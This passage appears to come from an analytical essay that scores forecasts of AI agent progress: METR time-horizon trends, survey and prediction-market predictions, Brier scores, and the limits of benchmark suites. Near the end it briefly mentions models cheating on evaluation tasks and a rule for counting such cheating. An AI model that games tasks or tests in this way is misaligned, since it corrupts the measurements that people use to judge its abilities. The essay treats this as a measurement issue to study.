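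The panel also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the public. The horizon has to double 2.4 times to grow from 1.5 to 8 hours, so the experts' answer implies a doubling time of 18 to 23 months, around three times as long as in their forecast for 2026. They may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately without checking whether the answers were consistent. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

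Some people who follow the measurements closely also expected too little progress. In January, Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published forecasts for 2026. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than its author expected, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations that already took those two into account.

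Prediction markets adjusted as new models appeared. In December 2025, traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave a 15% chance that the best model released by the end of August 2026 would have a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more (*Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*). By February, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, traders gave a 71% chance of more than 16 hours by the end of December 2026 (*Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*). The second question allowed four more months, but most of the difference probably reflects one new and very uncertain measurement.

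### Scoring the record

Most of the resolved forecasts for agents were too low. The survey and the two-step method both underestimated scores on Cybench, the survey also underestimated scores on OSWorld, and the two-step method underestimated scores on RE-Bench. The horizon trend from before 2025 would have been too low for every later record-setting model. The only clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of it.

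These errors don't justify adding a fixed correction to new forecasts. Almost all of them come from the same 18 months, when agents improved faster than before, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen independent ones. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to expect upward surprises will predict too much progress. For the next few months, though, the record supports extrapolating from a recent trend rather than one that goes back to 2019.

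Few of these forecasts can have a Brier score, because most gave a single number instead of a probability. The AI Digest survey included four questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of a risk from its models during 2025. The one on persuasion can't be scored, because OpenAI dropped that category. On the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score is

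(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²)/3 = 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A better result comes from Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, where traders in March 2026 gave a 79% chance that METR would estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours that year. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview met that condition in May, which gives a score of 0.04. Four events are far too few to judge whether anyone's probabilities are well calibrated.

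A forecast of the success rate on long tasks is even harder to score. If the true rate is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term is unavoidable, since even a perfect forecaster can't know how each run will turn out. In the worked example, suppose the true success rate on 20-hour tasks after a year is 44%. The correct forecast then has an expected score of 0.246, compared with 0.263 for the forecast of 57%. Showing with 95% confidence that the correct forecast was better would take about 220 unrelated tasks of that length, but version 1.1 of METR's suite has five tasks of 16 hours or more.

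The ceiling also prevents some forecasts from being scored, because METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is too uncertain to show whether the model's true horizon is above or below 16 hours. A forecast of 15% that the best model would pass that mark has a Brier score of 0.72 if the true horizon was above 16 hours and 0.02 if it was below. For a forecast of 71%, the scores are 0.08 and 0.50. A market can still settle its bets by METR's published figure, but the result doesn't show which traders understood AI progress better. One trader on the three-hour question had expected this problem, predicting that the existing tasks would become inadequate for measuring 50% horizons.

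The same measurement is too imprecise to show which doubling time was right. Starting from the 320 minutes that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days predict horizons of about 9, 11 and 15 hours for April 2026. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, easily includes the 11- and 15-hour predictions, and its lower limit is close to the 9-hour one. In the cyber results, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also above AISI's trend, but AISI couldn't tell how far above because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

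METR's new suite has much longer tasks, which may allow forecasters to score predictions about later models. Forecasts made with the old suite will still be hard to score, because changing the tasks can change a model's measured horizon. Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by stating in advance which version of the suite, which token limit and which rule for counting cheating a prediction uses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of cheating rule alone could make nearly any forecast for 2026 look right or wrong.
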